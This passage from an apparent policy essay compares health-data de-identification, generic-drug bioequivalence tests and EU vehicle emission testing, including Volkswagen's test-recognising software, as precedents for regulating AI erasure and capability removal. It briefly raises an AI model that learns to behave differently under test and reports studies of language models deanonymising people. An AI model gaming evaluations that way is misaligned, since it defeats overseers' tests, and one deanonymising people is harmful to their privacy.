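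These rates differ partly because they have different denominators. The 0.013% is the share of all patients who were re-identified using a general marketing database. The 10.6% is the share re-identified among people whose accident or illness had already been in the news. The first figure is more relevant to a regulator who wants to protect the typical patient, but a regulator who has to protect every patient must also consider the second.

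Expert determination has no comparable record. The enforcement office gets the documents only if it requests them, so outsiders rarely know what an expert approved, and there seems to be no published study of attempts to re-identify people in a representative set of approved datasets.

Cavoukian and Castro (2014) conclude from the evidence in *Big Data and Innovation, Setting the Record Straight* that de-identification works when done properly. The best-known attacks partly support them. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's hospital record using a voter register, but the record still contained a full date of birth and ZIP code, which safe harbor would later forbid. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, but this figure measures only how distinctive people are,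 and an attacker would still need a source that links those details to names.

Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No Silver Bullet* that such reassurance depends on unrealistic assumptions about what attackers know and do. Published attacks probably understate the risk, since a data broker or blackmailer who identifies patients has no reason to announce it, and researchers work within legal and ethical limits that criminals ignore. But journals may prefer successful attacks to failed ones, which would make the published success rates too high. The lack of known criminal attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the published rates don't measure how common such attacks are.

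Language models have since removed much of the labour that made it hard to re-identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used them to match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles of the same people. In the best case, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 interviews with scientists from a dataset that Anthropic had published without names. Using widely available models that could search the web, Li linked six of the interviews to particular scientific works and in some cases identified the interviewee.

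Neither study attacked medical records de-identified under HIPAA, so neither gives a failure rate for safe harbor or expert determination. But both attacked free text, where people describe their work and lives in ways that a list of 18 identifiers can't cover. The most reassuring results come from tables with a few columns, whereas the training data of large language models are mostly free text.

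## How drug regulators test whether a generic matches the original

An erasure rule may have to specify how far an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one, and drug regulators have long dealt with a similar question about generic medicines. A company that wants to sell a copy of an approved drug has to show that the copy delivers the same active ingredient into the blood in about the same amount and at about the same speed, a property called bioequivalence. It doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the original works. About 90% of US prescriptions are for generics, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026).

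Two products with the same active ingredient can behave quite differently, because the other ingredients and the manufacturing process affect how much of the drug the body absorbs. *Statistical issues in bioequivalance* (Senn, 2001) describes a trial of two inhaled powders of the asthma drug formoterol. The same company had developed both, and one was four times as potent as the other.

### The crossover study

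The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the usual study in *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026). Healthy adults take one dose of the generic and one of the original, in random order. They wait more than five half-lives between doses (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug), so at most about 3% of the first dose remains. After each dose, staff take 12 to 18 blood samples and measure the drug's concentration in each.

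The company then compares two quantities. Total exposure, or AUC, is the area under the curve of concentration against time. Peak concentration, or $C_{max}$, is the highest point of that curve. Total exposure shows how much of the drug the body absorbed, because

$$AUC = \frac{f \times D}{CL},$$

where $D$ is the dose, $f$ is the fraction absorbed and $CL$ is the rate at which the body clears the drug. When the same person takes the same dose of both products, $D$ and $CL$ should be about the same each time, so the ratio of the two AUCs gives the ratio of the fractions absorbed. If different people took the two products, differences in how fast they clear the drug would blur the comparison. Peak concentration is a rougher measure of speed, since it also depends on how much of the drug the body absorbs.

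### The 80–125% rule

For each quantity, the company divides the generic's average by the original's and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio. The whole interval must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. This range is the equivalence margin, which covers differences the regulator treats as too small to matter. FDA rounds the ends of the interval to two decimal places, so a lower end of 79.99% fails and 80.00% passes. This rule avoids the sort of dispute that the 0.09 limit for clinical reports could cause over groups of exactly 11.

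The range looks lopsided, but it is symmetric for ratios. If a generic delivers 80% as much drug as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic. On a logarithmic scale the two limits are equally far from zero, which represents a perfect match:

$$\ln 0.80 = -0.223, \qquad \ln 1.25 = +0.223.$$

With limits of 80% and 120%, whether a generic passed could depend on which product was the numerator of the ratio. A ratio of 0.82 would be inside the limits, but its reciprocal, 1.22, would be outside.

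The company starts from the presumption that the products differ too much, and has to rule out both a true ratio of 0.80 or lower and one of 1.25 or higher. It tests each possibility separately, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling it out, in a procedure called two one-sided tests. The true ratio can't be both too low and too high, so the overall chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, not 10%. Checking that a 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits gives the same result, because the interval leaves out 5% at each end.

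### A worked example

Suppose a person's exposure to the same drug typically varies by 25% from one dose to the next. On the log scale, that corresponds to a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{\ln(1 + 0.25^2)} = 0.246$. With $n$ volunteers, half taking each product first, and an observed ratio $r$, the interval runs from

$$r \times e^{-t s\sqrt{2/n}} \quad \text{to} \quad r \times e^{+t s\sqrt{2/n}}.$$

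The multiplier $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and is about 1.72 for 24 volunteers and 1.68 for 48.

| Volunteers | Observed ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.07 | Pass |
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.99 | Fail |
| 48 | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.96 | Pass |

The study in the second row leaves open whether the generic is adequate, because the true ratio could be 0.78 or 0.99. Under this rule, an inconclusive result means no approval, so the uncertainty counts against the applicant, who can reduce it by paying to recruit more volunteers. If the true ratio is 0.88, the generic has about a 36% chance of passing with 24 volunteers, 59% with 48 and 85% with 96. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the chance never exceeds 5%, however many volunteers the applicant recruits.

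Good products sometimes fail too. BEBAC, an Austrian consultancy that specialises in these studies, simulated 100 studies, each comparing two identical products in 24 volunteers with 25% variation, and 15 failed. A company can lower that risk by enrolling more volunteers. FDA's 2022 draft guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, recommends enough volunteers for at least an 80% chance of passing, and never fewer than 12.

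Repeated attempts would make a false pass more likely, as they do under the Chinese content standard. The company must therefore submit every study of the same formulation, including the failures, which FDA asks it to explain. The draft also discourages adding volunteers beyond the planned number unless the company specified in advance how it would add them and control the error rate. The company can't drop a volunteer's results merely because they look odd. It needs a record, made at the time, of something that went wrong, such as the volunteer not swallowing the tablet.

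A generic that delivered 20% less drug than the original would almost never pass, though people sometimes think the rule allows it. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit et al., 2009) reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA had approved over 12 years and found an average difference from the original of about 3.6% in total exposure and 4.4% in peak concentration.

### Why "no significant difference" was the wrong test

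Regulators took about two decades to arrive at this rule. In 1971 the FDA investigated a manufacturer of the heart drug digoxin whose staff mixed the ingredients by rolling a drum across the floor a few times. The tablets' drug content ranged from 10% to 156%, according to a former FDA official quoted by BEBAC. A 1972 guideline called for a generic's average exposure to be within 20% of the original's. At first, analysts compared exposure by plotting curves of drug concentration in the blood on paper, cutting them out and weighing them.

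That comparison did not account for chance. FDA also adopted an "80/20 rule", under which a generic passed if a statistical test found no significant difference from the original and the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Other researchers and journals often used only the first condition. As with the laboratory trial of AI help for novices, finding no significant difference may only mean that the data are too noisy to reveal one.

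A study of the epilepsy drug phenytoin shows the danger of treating a generic as equivalent because no statistically significant difference was found. After patients in Austria suffered phenytoin poisoning, researchers including BEBAC's author compared three generics sold there with the original. One delivered about 34% more drug, but the results varied so much that the difference wasn't significant, so the researchers classed it as equivalent. The journal's reviewers had insisted on that test. Under today's rule, that generic would fail by a wide margin because its 90% confidence interval runs from 96% to 203% of the original.

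In 1987 the FDA statistician Donald Schuirmann compared the 80/20 rule with two one-sided tests. The 80/20 rule accepts any difference smaller than a multiple of the study's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, so a less precise study can pass with a larger difference. With two one-sided tests, the company must subtract its allowance for error from the margin, so a less precise study needs a smaller difference to pass. The table applies both methods to a drug with 25% variation.

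| Volunteers | Lowest ratio accepted as "no significant difference" | Lowest ratio accepted by two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The 80/20 rule's second condition would have excluded only the study with 12 volunteers. Among the remaining studies, a company that paid for 96 volunteers would have faced a stricter standard than one that paid for 24.

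According to Senn, a test for a difference limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalent products different. This protects the manufacturer, but patients need a limit on the chance of wrongly declaring different products equivalent.

The FDA also used a "75/75 rule", under which a generic passed if at least 75% of volunteers had a ratio between 75% and 125%. The rule did not account for sample size, so three volunteers out of four would have been enough.

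Under two one-sided tests, a product fails even with an observed ratio of exactly 1 if the study is so noisy that the interval is wider than the entire margin. Statisticians have devised tests that pass more products in such cases while keeping the chance of a false pass at 5%. But Senn points out that with very noisy data, such a test can pass a product whose observed ratio is outside the margin, which regulators would be extremely unlikely to allow.

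In 1992, FDA issued guidance recommending two one-sided tests, using logarithms and the 80–125% range. The statute still defines a generic as bioequivalent if its absorption does "not show a significant difference" from the original's. A statistician might read that as describing the test that failed in the phenytoin study. The 80–125% range and the burden of proof come from FDA's guidance, which isn't legally binding, and a company can propose another method that satisfies the statute.

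### Where the 20% came from

Nobody appears to have derived the 20% from data on how patients respond. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) attributes the range to "a clinical judgment" that products outside it should not reach the market. BEBAC considers the 20% arbitrary, as it would any other figure.

The upper limit changed partly for mathematical reasons. When regulators began to analyse ratios on a log scale, the old range of 80–120% was no longer symmetric, and experts disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted to keep the range 40 percentage points wide, which would have given about 82–122%. Others wanted to keep the upper limit of 120% for safety, which would have raised the lower limit to 83.3%. A third group wanted to keep the lower limit of 80% and raise the upper limit to 125%. Regulators adopted the third proposal, which was the most lenient and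 which its supporters defended partly on the grounds that the numbers were convenient.

Some evidence supports the margin. According to BEBAC, the makers of original drugs tried in the early 1980s to show that products could pass a blood-level comparison and still perform differently in patients, but they failed. They had a strong commercial motive, because success would have forced generic companies to run huge clinical trials. But clinical trials are poor at detecting small differences, so this history supports the margin only as a rough guide.

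### Different limits for different drugs

One margin doesn't suit every drug. FDA calls a drug highly variable if a person's exposure or peak concentration varies by 30% or more between doses of the same product. At 50% variation, a company whose generic has a true ratio of 0.95 would need about 98 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 28 at 25% variation. Testing that many healthy people is expensive and exposes them to a drug they don't need. Patients taking the original also already experience swings that large in its effect from dose to dose.

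FDA therefore lets companies widen the limits in proportion to the original's variation. In a scaled study, volunteers take the original at least twice, which shows how much it varies within one person. If that variation has a standard deviation $s_R$ of at least 0.294 on the log scale, the limits become

$$e^{\pm (\ln 1.25 / 0.25)\, s_R}.$$

The observed ratio must still be between 80% and 125%, so a company can't use the wider limits to sell a generic whose average is far from the original's.

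For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose can cause serious harm or leave a patient untreated, FDA tightens the limits instead. Volunteers take each product twice. The generic must meet both the scaled limits and the ordinary ones, and must not vary much more from dose to dose than the original.

| Variation of the original within a person | Limits for most drugs | Limits for narrow-index drugs |
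|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80–125% | 95–105% |
| 10% | 80–125% | 90–111% |
| 25% | 80–125% | 80–125% |
| 50% | 66–152% | 80–125% |

Scaling brings back some of the old problem, because careless measurement can make the original look more variable than it is, which widens the limits. In its draft, the FDA tells companies to ensure that extreme values don't inflate the variation. The formula also makes the limits jump from 80–125% just below the threshold of 0.294 to about 77–130% just above it, so a tiny difference in measured variation can decide whether a product passes.

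European regulators have used a more cautious version for highly variable drugs, widening the limits only for peak concentration and never beyond 69.84–143.19%. The main regulators now largely agree on the basic study. Through the International Council for Harmonisation, where they coordinate their standards, they produced M13A, a common guideline for ordinary tablets and capsules that FDA published in October 2024. FDA (2026) announced two final guidances in May 2026. One aligns its advice on blood-level studies with M13A, and the other replaces the 2001 statistical guidance and brings together the methods for highly variable and narrow-index drugs.

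### What an average can hide

The usual test compares averages, so it can pass a generic that suits some people badly. In an example from BEBAC with 12 volunteers, nine absorbed 75% to 102% as much from the generic as from the original, but the other three absorbed 54% to 77% more. The 90% confidence interval for the average runs from 87% to 122%, so the product passes. With only one dose of each product per person, nobody can tell whether those three would always absorb more from the generic or just happened to that day.

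The FDA's 2001 guidance introduced "individual bioequivalence", a method that uses repeated doses to measure whether the difference between two products varies from person to person. By 2022 the agency was no longer using it. Senn had argued that regulators first needed to clarify what these studies were for, and that guidelines on individual bioequivalence might prove unnecessary.

Blood levels are also a proxy for whether the drug works and is safe. The proxy is reasonable for a drug that reaches its target through the blood, but not for one that acts where the patient applies it, as many skin creams do. For some of these products, FDA may recommend a clinical comparison or laboratory tests. A study covers only the batches the volunteers took. Roy reports that until recently FDA only periodically tested samples of drugs already on sale, and in November 2026 the agency announced that it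 would test more.

### Fabricated results

The 5% limit on false passes holds only if the data are genuine. Companies usually hire a contract laboratory to run the study, and some laboratories have made up results. In March, FDA (2025) announced that Raptim Research, a laboratory near Mumbai, had falsified data from laboratory tests of products, and that companies had submitted the data in applications. FDA also had concerns about how Raptim ran its studies in people, which it said it would review case by case.

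FDA gave companies whose approved drugs relied on the rejected tests 30 days to say whether they would repeat the tests elsewhere or withdraw the drug. Those that chose to repeat the tests had a year to submit new results. In the meantime, FDA changed certain drugs' rating to "BX", which means doctors can still prescribe them but FDA doesn't recommend that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the original. The agency said it had no information that the drugs were unsafe or ineffective. This kept the medicines available while removing much of the commercial benefit of the false results. But the response was slow, since FDA had begun the relevant inspections in 2019.

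Raptim was the sixth laboratory since 2011 about which FDA had issued such a public notice, according to a list in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026). Ren, who works on these reviews at FDA, writes that to detect fabrication, reviewers use software to search for volunteers whose concentration curves are nearly identical, and compare the results with studies of the same drug at other laboratories. At one site, inspectors found a notebook that listed pairs of volunteers with matching curves. Some products had also failed in larger studies elsewhere and then passed with fewer volunteers at that site. This can happen by chance, but a good product should pass more easily in a larger study, so a repeated pattern gives inspectors a reason to look at the original records.

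## How vehicle emission limits are tested and how the tests were evaded

Volkswagen cheated in emission tests by making its diesel cars run more cleanly during the official test than on the road. The test data were genuine, whereas a laboratory that cheats in a drug study has to invent data. The EU has since added a test on public roads, which needed its own allowance for measurement error. Courts still disagree about which engine designs count as cheating.

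The pollutants in dispute are nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which harm health and help form ozone and fine particles. The EU has lowered its NOx limit for diesel cars in stages from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre.

### From prototype to used car

A national authority first tests an early example of a new model. If it passes, the manufacturer can sell cars of that type throughout the EU. In the laboratory, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*, a report by Britain's vehicle standards agency on its 2022 tests, describes the pattern used until 2017, which took 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. The current pattern takes 30 minutes and covers 23 km at higher speeds. Using a fixed pattern makes results comparable, but a car's software can easily recognise the test.

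Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads. Technicians attach a portable instrument to the exhaust and drive for one and a half to two hours through towns, countryside and motorways. The car must stay within the limit over the whole trip and over the urban part alone. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the road test, explains that a trip counts only if it meets requirements for altitude, driving style and other conditions. A manufacturer can therefore predict roughly how the car will be driven, but not every change of speed.

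Approval covers a design, so the manufacturer must also show that the cars leaving the factory match it. Later, authorities test cars in use, up to an age of five years or 100,000 km, and independent testers can do this too.

DVSA borrows its cars from hire fleets, so manufacturers can't prepare them. It runs the official laboratory test, repeats it with a warm engine and then drives the same speed pattern on a track. A car that pollutes much more in the unofficial tests may contain a prohibited strategy, so DVSA asks the manufacturer to explain.

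Software may also change how the engine runs for legitimate reasons. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) requires newer cars to signal through their diagnostic socket when they switch from their normal emission strategy to another. The manufacturer must document each strategy so that an independent tester can judge whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or may come from a prohibited device.

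### Deciding from three cars

EU Regulation 2017/1151 set out a procedure for deciding whether production meets the limit without testing many cars. The tester measures at least three cars and calculates their average emissions $\bar{x}$ and the variance $s^2$, which shows how much they differ. With a limit $L$ and $N$ cars tested so far, production passes if

$$\bar{x} < 1.05L - \frac{s^2}{L}$$

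and fails if

$$\bar{x} > 1.05L - \frac{N-3}{13} \times \frac{s^2}{L}.$$

If the average lies between the two values, the tester measures another car and calculates again. The factor of 1.05 allows for inaccurate measurements.

Suppose the limit $L$ is 80 mg/km and the standard deviation $s$ stays at 20 mg/km. Then $s^2/L$ is 5, and the thresholds are:

| Cars tested | Pass if the average is below | Fail if the average is above |
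|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| 12 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| 16 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

The undecided range shrinks with each car tested and disappears at the sixteenth, so the procedure always ends in a pass or a fail. For a very clean or very dirty model, testing three cars is usually enough.

If emissions follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a model with a true average of 60 mg/km has about a 2% chance of failing after the first three cars are tested. A model that averages 100 mg/km has about a 4% chance of passing at that stage, and one that averages 88 mg/km, or 10% over the limit, has about a 24% chance. Testing more cars when the first three are inconclusive raises each of these error rates somewhat. The rule therefore detects large excesses with few tests but often misses small ones.

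The rule also concerns averages across cars. UN Regulation 83, which used an older procedure, stated that a batch in which 40% of the cars exceeded the limit should pass 95% of the time, and a batch in which 65% exceeded it should pass 10% of the time. This is defensible for exhaust because people breathe a mixture of fumes from many cars, so a clean car partly makes up for a dirty one. It would be a poor model for a ban on abusive images, because a harmless answer to one user does not help the victim of an image made for another.

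### The conformity factor

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and traffic and weather vary between trips. The Commission therefore multiplied the laboratory limit by a conformity factor to set the road-test limit.

| Stage | Conformity factor for NOx | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km |
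| Euro 6e, from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

According to DieselNet, the Commission adopted the temporary factor of 2.1 together with a final factor of 1.5, of which 0.5 was the margin for error. The extra 0.6 in the temporary factor, worth 48 mg/km, gave manufacturers time to adapt. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a briefing from the Commission's own scientists, attributes the temporary factor to statistical uncertainty in the procedure and the equipment, but that can't be the full explanation.

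The margin fell as the instruments improved and scientists studied them more closely. In 2020 the Joint Research Centre estimated that a margin of 0.32 would be enough, and in 2021 it lowered that estimate to 0.23. The Commission set the margin at 0.10 for Euro 6e but changed how testers calculate the result at the same time, so this figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

Adding the margin to the limit resolves measurement uncertainty in the manufacturer's favor. A car that measures 87 mg/km on the road passes under Euro 6e, though its true emissions are probably above 80. If the EU treated uncertainty as drug regulators do, the manufacturer would have to show that the car's true emissions were not above the limit, so the car would have to measure below about 73 mg/km to pass.

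Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. The Commission could fill in technical details, but Parliament and the member states had set the limit of 80 mg/km in legislation, and the court held that a factor of 2.1 in effect changed it. The court did not decide whether the instruments needed an allowance.

The Commission then asked the legislature to adopt the factors itself. Parliament wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022, while the member states objected to phasing them out without evidence that the instruments had become accurate enough. The two sides had not agreed by April 2021.

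In January 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, overturned the 2018 judgment, ruling that the cities had no right to sue (*Allemagne*, 2022). They could sue only if the Commission's regulation "directly concerned" them, and the court held that it didn't, because they kept their power to restrict traffic. It therefore dismissed their case without deciding whether the Commission could set the factor.

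A rule-writer can avoid this dispute by separating the temporary relaxation from the allowance for measurement error, which the factor of 2.1 combined. The legislature should set the limit and any temporary relaxation that gives industry time to adapt. A technical agency can set the allowance, provided that the law caps it and requires the agency to publish its evidence and lower the allowance as measurement improves. Without these constraints, an agency could use an allowance for errors in grading an AI model's answers to raise the permitted failure rate. The law should also specify who may challenge the allowance, since the people who bear the extra harm may otherwise have no way to do so.

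Euro 7, the next set of standards, was adopted in 2024 and applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026. It keeps the diesel NOx limit at 80 mg/km and requires cars to monitor their own emissions. It apparently still relies on the road test in UN Regulation 168, which has the same 10% margin as Euro 6e. Euro 7 also prohibits "manipulation devices and manipulation strategies". Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, notes that manufacturers must document their normal emission strategy but may leave out an alternative one if, for instance, it doesn't raise emissions above the limits.

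### How Volkswagen recognised the test

An engine can reduce NOx by recirculating some of its exhaust gas, which lowers the oxygen level and temperature of combustion. But this also tends to increase fuel consumption and soot, which can clog parts of the engine. A manufacturer has reasons to recirculate less exhaust when nobody is measuring emissions.

Volkswagen's EA189 engine started in a mode that recirculated a lot of exhaust. Its software compared how the car was driven with the predictable pattern of the laboratory test. Once the car accelerated in a way that didn't match, typically after a few seconds, the software switched to a second mode that recirculated less exhaust and emitted much more NOx, enough to fail the official test. Another manufacturer reportedly used a cruder method, switching modes after 22 minutes because the test lasted 20.

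Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without looking for the software. In 2013 they used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. Two were Volkswagens, and one of these emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx. US regulators began an investigation in 2014. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems. It admitted using the software only after the regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in September 2015.

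Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation. French investigators later estimated what cars with such software would have emitted if exhaust recirculation had worked on the road as it did in the test. The cars would have emitted about 50% less NOx, especially in towns, but probably about 5% more carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide.

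In 2016 the British transport department tested other manufacturers' cars and found no software like Volkswagen's. But on the road, many of the cars emitted far more than the laboratory limits allowed. Their manufacturers said the cars reduced exhaust recirculation at low temperatures to prevent soot deposits, and courts then had to decide whether that was also illegal.

### Two readings of "defeat device"

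EU law bans defeat devices, which it defines as design elements that sense temperature, speed or anything else "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and that make those controls less effective in conditions expected in normal use. The ban has exceptions, including one for devices needed to protect the engine from damage and to keep the vehicle safe.

*GSMB Invest*, a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a Volkswagen whose software let exhaust recirculation work fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had installed the software in a 2017 update, after the emissions scandal. The dealer argued that all makers of diesel cars of that generation used such a "temperature window" and that the German authority had accepted it.

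The court held that the window was a defeat device, because Europeans normally drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes than the window covered. A manufacturer could justify such a device only if the device prevented an immediate risk to the engine that created a specific hazard while driving, and if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the car. Even then, a device that operated for most of the year under normal conditions could not be justified. In a later case, the court treated a 15% reduction in exhaust recirculation as enough to count as a defeat device. On this reading, a manufacturer can break the law without trying to recognise the test.

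The English High Court took a narrower view on 10 July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants. It examined 20 sample cars made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged about 40 defeat devices, only about seven of which were said to recognise the test cycle. They did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

According to the High Court's own summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making emission controls work better during it. Worse performance on the road isn't enough without an intention to make the controls behave differently under test.

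After Brexit, English courts may take account of new EU judgments but don't have to follow them. Cockerill, the judge, gave several reasons for departing from *GSMB Invest*. The EU court had decided the case on limited evidence about one engine, and the parties had accepted that temperatures below 15°C were normal, which the manufacturers in the London case disputed. The EU court had also relied on an Austrian court's statement that diesel cars must meet a NOx requirement in a cold-weather test at −7°C, but that test didn't apply to diesels.

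The mistake may matter less than the English judgment suggests, because the legislature evidently cared about NOx in cold weather even though it set no limit for those conditions. The same EU rule required manufacturers to show that any equipment for cleaning NOx from the exhaust warmed up within 400 seconds at −7°C, and authorities could not approve a car without that evidence. For exhaust recirculation, manufacturers only had to describe how it worked in the cold.

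Cockerill thought the claimants' case would make all or nearly all diesel cars of that generation illegal, since engines need some adjustments to run properly. But a definition based on intention lets a manufacturer keep a design that is much dirtier on the road if it wasn't meant to distinguish the test from ordinary driving. It would also be hard to apply to an AI model that learned to behave differently under test without anyone designing it to.

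### Proving that a device made a difference

The High Court rejected most of the claims, but it made adverse findings about a coolant-temperature device that Mercedes had removed from its cars with an update in December 2015, and about a fuel injection method in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. In case its definition of a defeat device was wrong, the court also applied a broader one. Under that definition, most of the allegations would still have failed, but the court would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from every manufacturer in the trial.

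One reason so many would have failed is that claimants have to prove that a device reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls. The High Court held that analysing the software and engine design on paper will usually not be enough without test data. But it also found that the tests were hard to interpret and that no method of isolating one device's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. If claimants prove that a device exists, the manufacturer has to prove that an exception applies. Germany's highest civil court normally puts this burden on the manufacturer too.

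The London tests had many practical weaknesses. The cars were old, and engineers had to restore their original software. The testers drove on the road only in April and May, in moderate or warm weather, so those drives provided little evidence of how the cars behaved in severe cold. Some of the disputed functions did not switch on during any test. For others, no test could separate the function's effect from everything else the engine was doing.

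There were also too few repeats. An expert for Mercedes considered a spread of plus or minus 10% typical when testers repeat a test on the same rollers. If that range covers 95% of results, the standard deviation is about 5%. The number of tests needed with the device on, and again with it off, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of $d$ per cent is then about

$$n = 2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{5}{d}\right)^2.$$

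Detecting a 10% change takes about four tests in each condition, a 5% change about 16, and a 1% change nearly 400. If a law bans any reduction in effectiveness, nobody can realistically prove the smallest violations by testing. A rule-writer could set a minimum reduction that counts as a violation, or let a regulator rely on the design documents when a device has no plausible legitimate function.

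Whether a device's design is unlawful is a separate question from whether the device has a measured effect. A court ruled against the Mercedes coolant device even though engineers who disabled it found no material difference in NOx during the old laboratory test.

On 8 October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal the judgment, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says their lawyers intend to do so. The High Court scheduled a trial for October on compensation and other remedies. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes told the court its customers had suffered no loss.

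### Whether road testing reduced emissions

The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road since 2015, using the same method for old and new models. About a quarter were models approved before the road test became compulsory. Most of the older diesels emitted far more NOx than the laboratory limits of 180 or 80 mg/km, and some emitted several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits.

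If those 90 cars were a random sample, we could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 3.3% of cars fail. But the scientists chose models partly by sales and by the risk they posed, so the sample wasn't quite random. The Joint Research Centre also helped develop the road test, so it had an interest in finding that the test worked.

British results support the same conclusion. DVSA tested seven diesel models under the road procedure and measured between 5.6 and 72.1 mg/km of NOx. The road limits were 114.4 or 168 mg/km, depending on the model. All seven would have met the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, so none needed the conformity factor to pass.

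These comparisons can't separate the effect of the road test from that of other changes after 2015, including better technology, bad publicity and the threat of prosecution. Still, the improvement was much larger for diesels, where the gap between laboratory and road had been widest, than for petrol cars. One would expect this pattern if the road test forced manufacturers to use emission controls outside the laboratory.

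Both sets of results cover only trips that satisfy the rules of the road test, so they do not show how much the same cars emit in conditions the rules exclude. The British procedure also divides emissions measured below 3°C by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit, which allows a car to emit more in the cold.

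## Choosing between numeric limits, expert judgement and required procedures

Regulators of health data, generic drugs and car exhaust all tolerate some failures, but their rules take different forms. A rule-writer for AI can set a numeric limit in the statute or in a technical standard that an agency can update, leave the decision to experts applying a general test, or require developers to follow a procedure.

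### The three precedents side by side

| | De-identified health data | Generic drugs | Car exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | The chance that someone could identify a person | How much drug reaches the blood, and how fast | Milligrams of pollutant per kilometre |
| Compared with | What a likely recipient could find out | The original drug, in the same volunteers | A fixed limit |
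| Does the law fix a number? | For some details under safe harbor, but not for expert determination | Only in FDA guidance | Yes, in legislation |
| Who bears the uncertainty? | Mostly patients, since an expert's opinion is enough | The manufacturer | Mostly the public, in the road test |
| Is anyone trying to defeat the protection? | Yes, outsiders who want to identify people | Not the patients, though some laboratories invent data | Sometimes the manufacturer |
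| Does anyone revisit the approval? | Only if the expert sets a time limit | FDA tests some drugs on sale and can downgrade a rating | Yes, authorities test cars in use |

The form of each rule partly reflects how easy the result is to measure. Instruments measure exhaust directly, so legislators could set a limit in milligrams. US health officials left the chance of re-identification to expert judgement because no instrument can measure it. Laboratories can measure a drug in the blood precisely, but the size of difference that matters medically varies from drug to drug, so FDA keeps its limits in guidance that it can change without a new statute.

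### Which duty resembles which precedent

Erasure is most like the approval of a generic drug. In both cases the law accepts a product that differs from a reference by no more than a stated margin. But a drug company can buy the original drug, whereas the reference for erasure is a model retrained without the erased data, which someone has to build. If one training run costs $50 million and a fair comparison needs five, the references for one batch of erasure requests cost $250 million. A developer could use smaller models as references, but the regulator would then need evidence that the results carry over to large ones.

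The analogy also fails because drug regulators compare averages, while a developer must erase the data of every person who makes a valid request. Thorough erasure for one person doesn't make up for ignoring another's request. Patients also don't try to make a generic drug fail, whereas someone who wants to know whether a neighbour's medical history was in the training data will look for the most revealing test.

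Capability removal is closer to de-identification. A hospital that publishes records and a company that publishes a model both want to release something useful without letting a skilled stranger recover what they removed. The stranger can use outside resources, such as a voter register to identify patients, or scientific papers and further training to restore a model's capability. Better techniques weaken the protection over time, and nobody can recall the copies. Under HIPAA, an expert judges whether a likely recipient could identify patients with reasonably available means, and that test would need little rewriting to apply to models.

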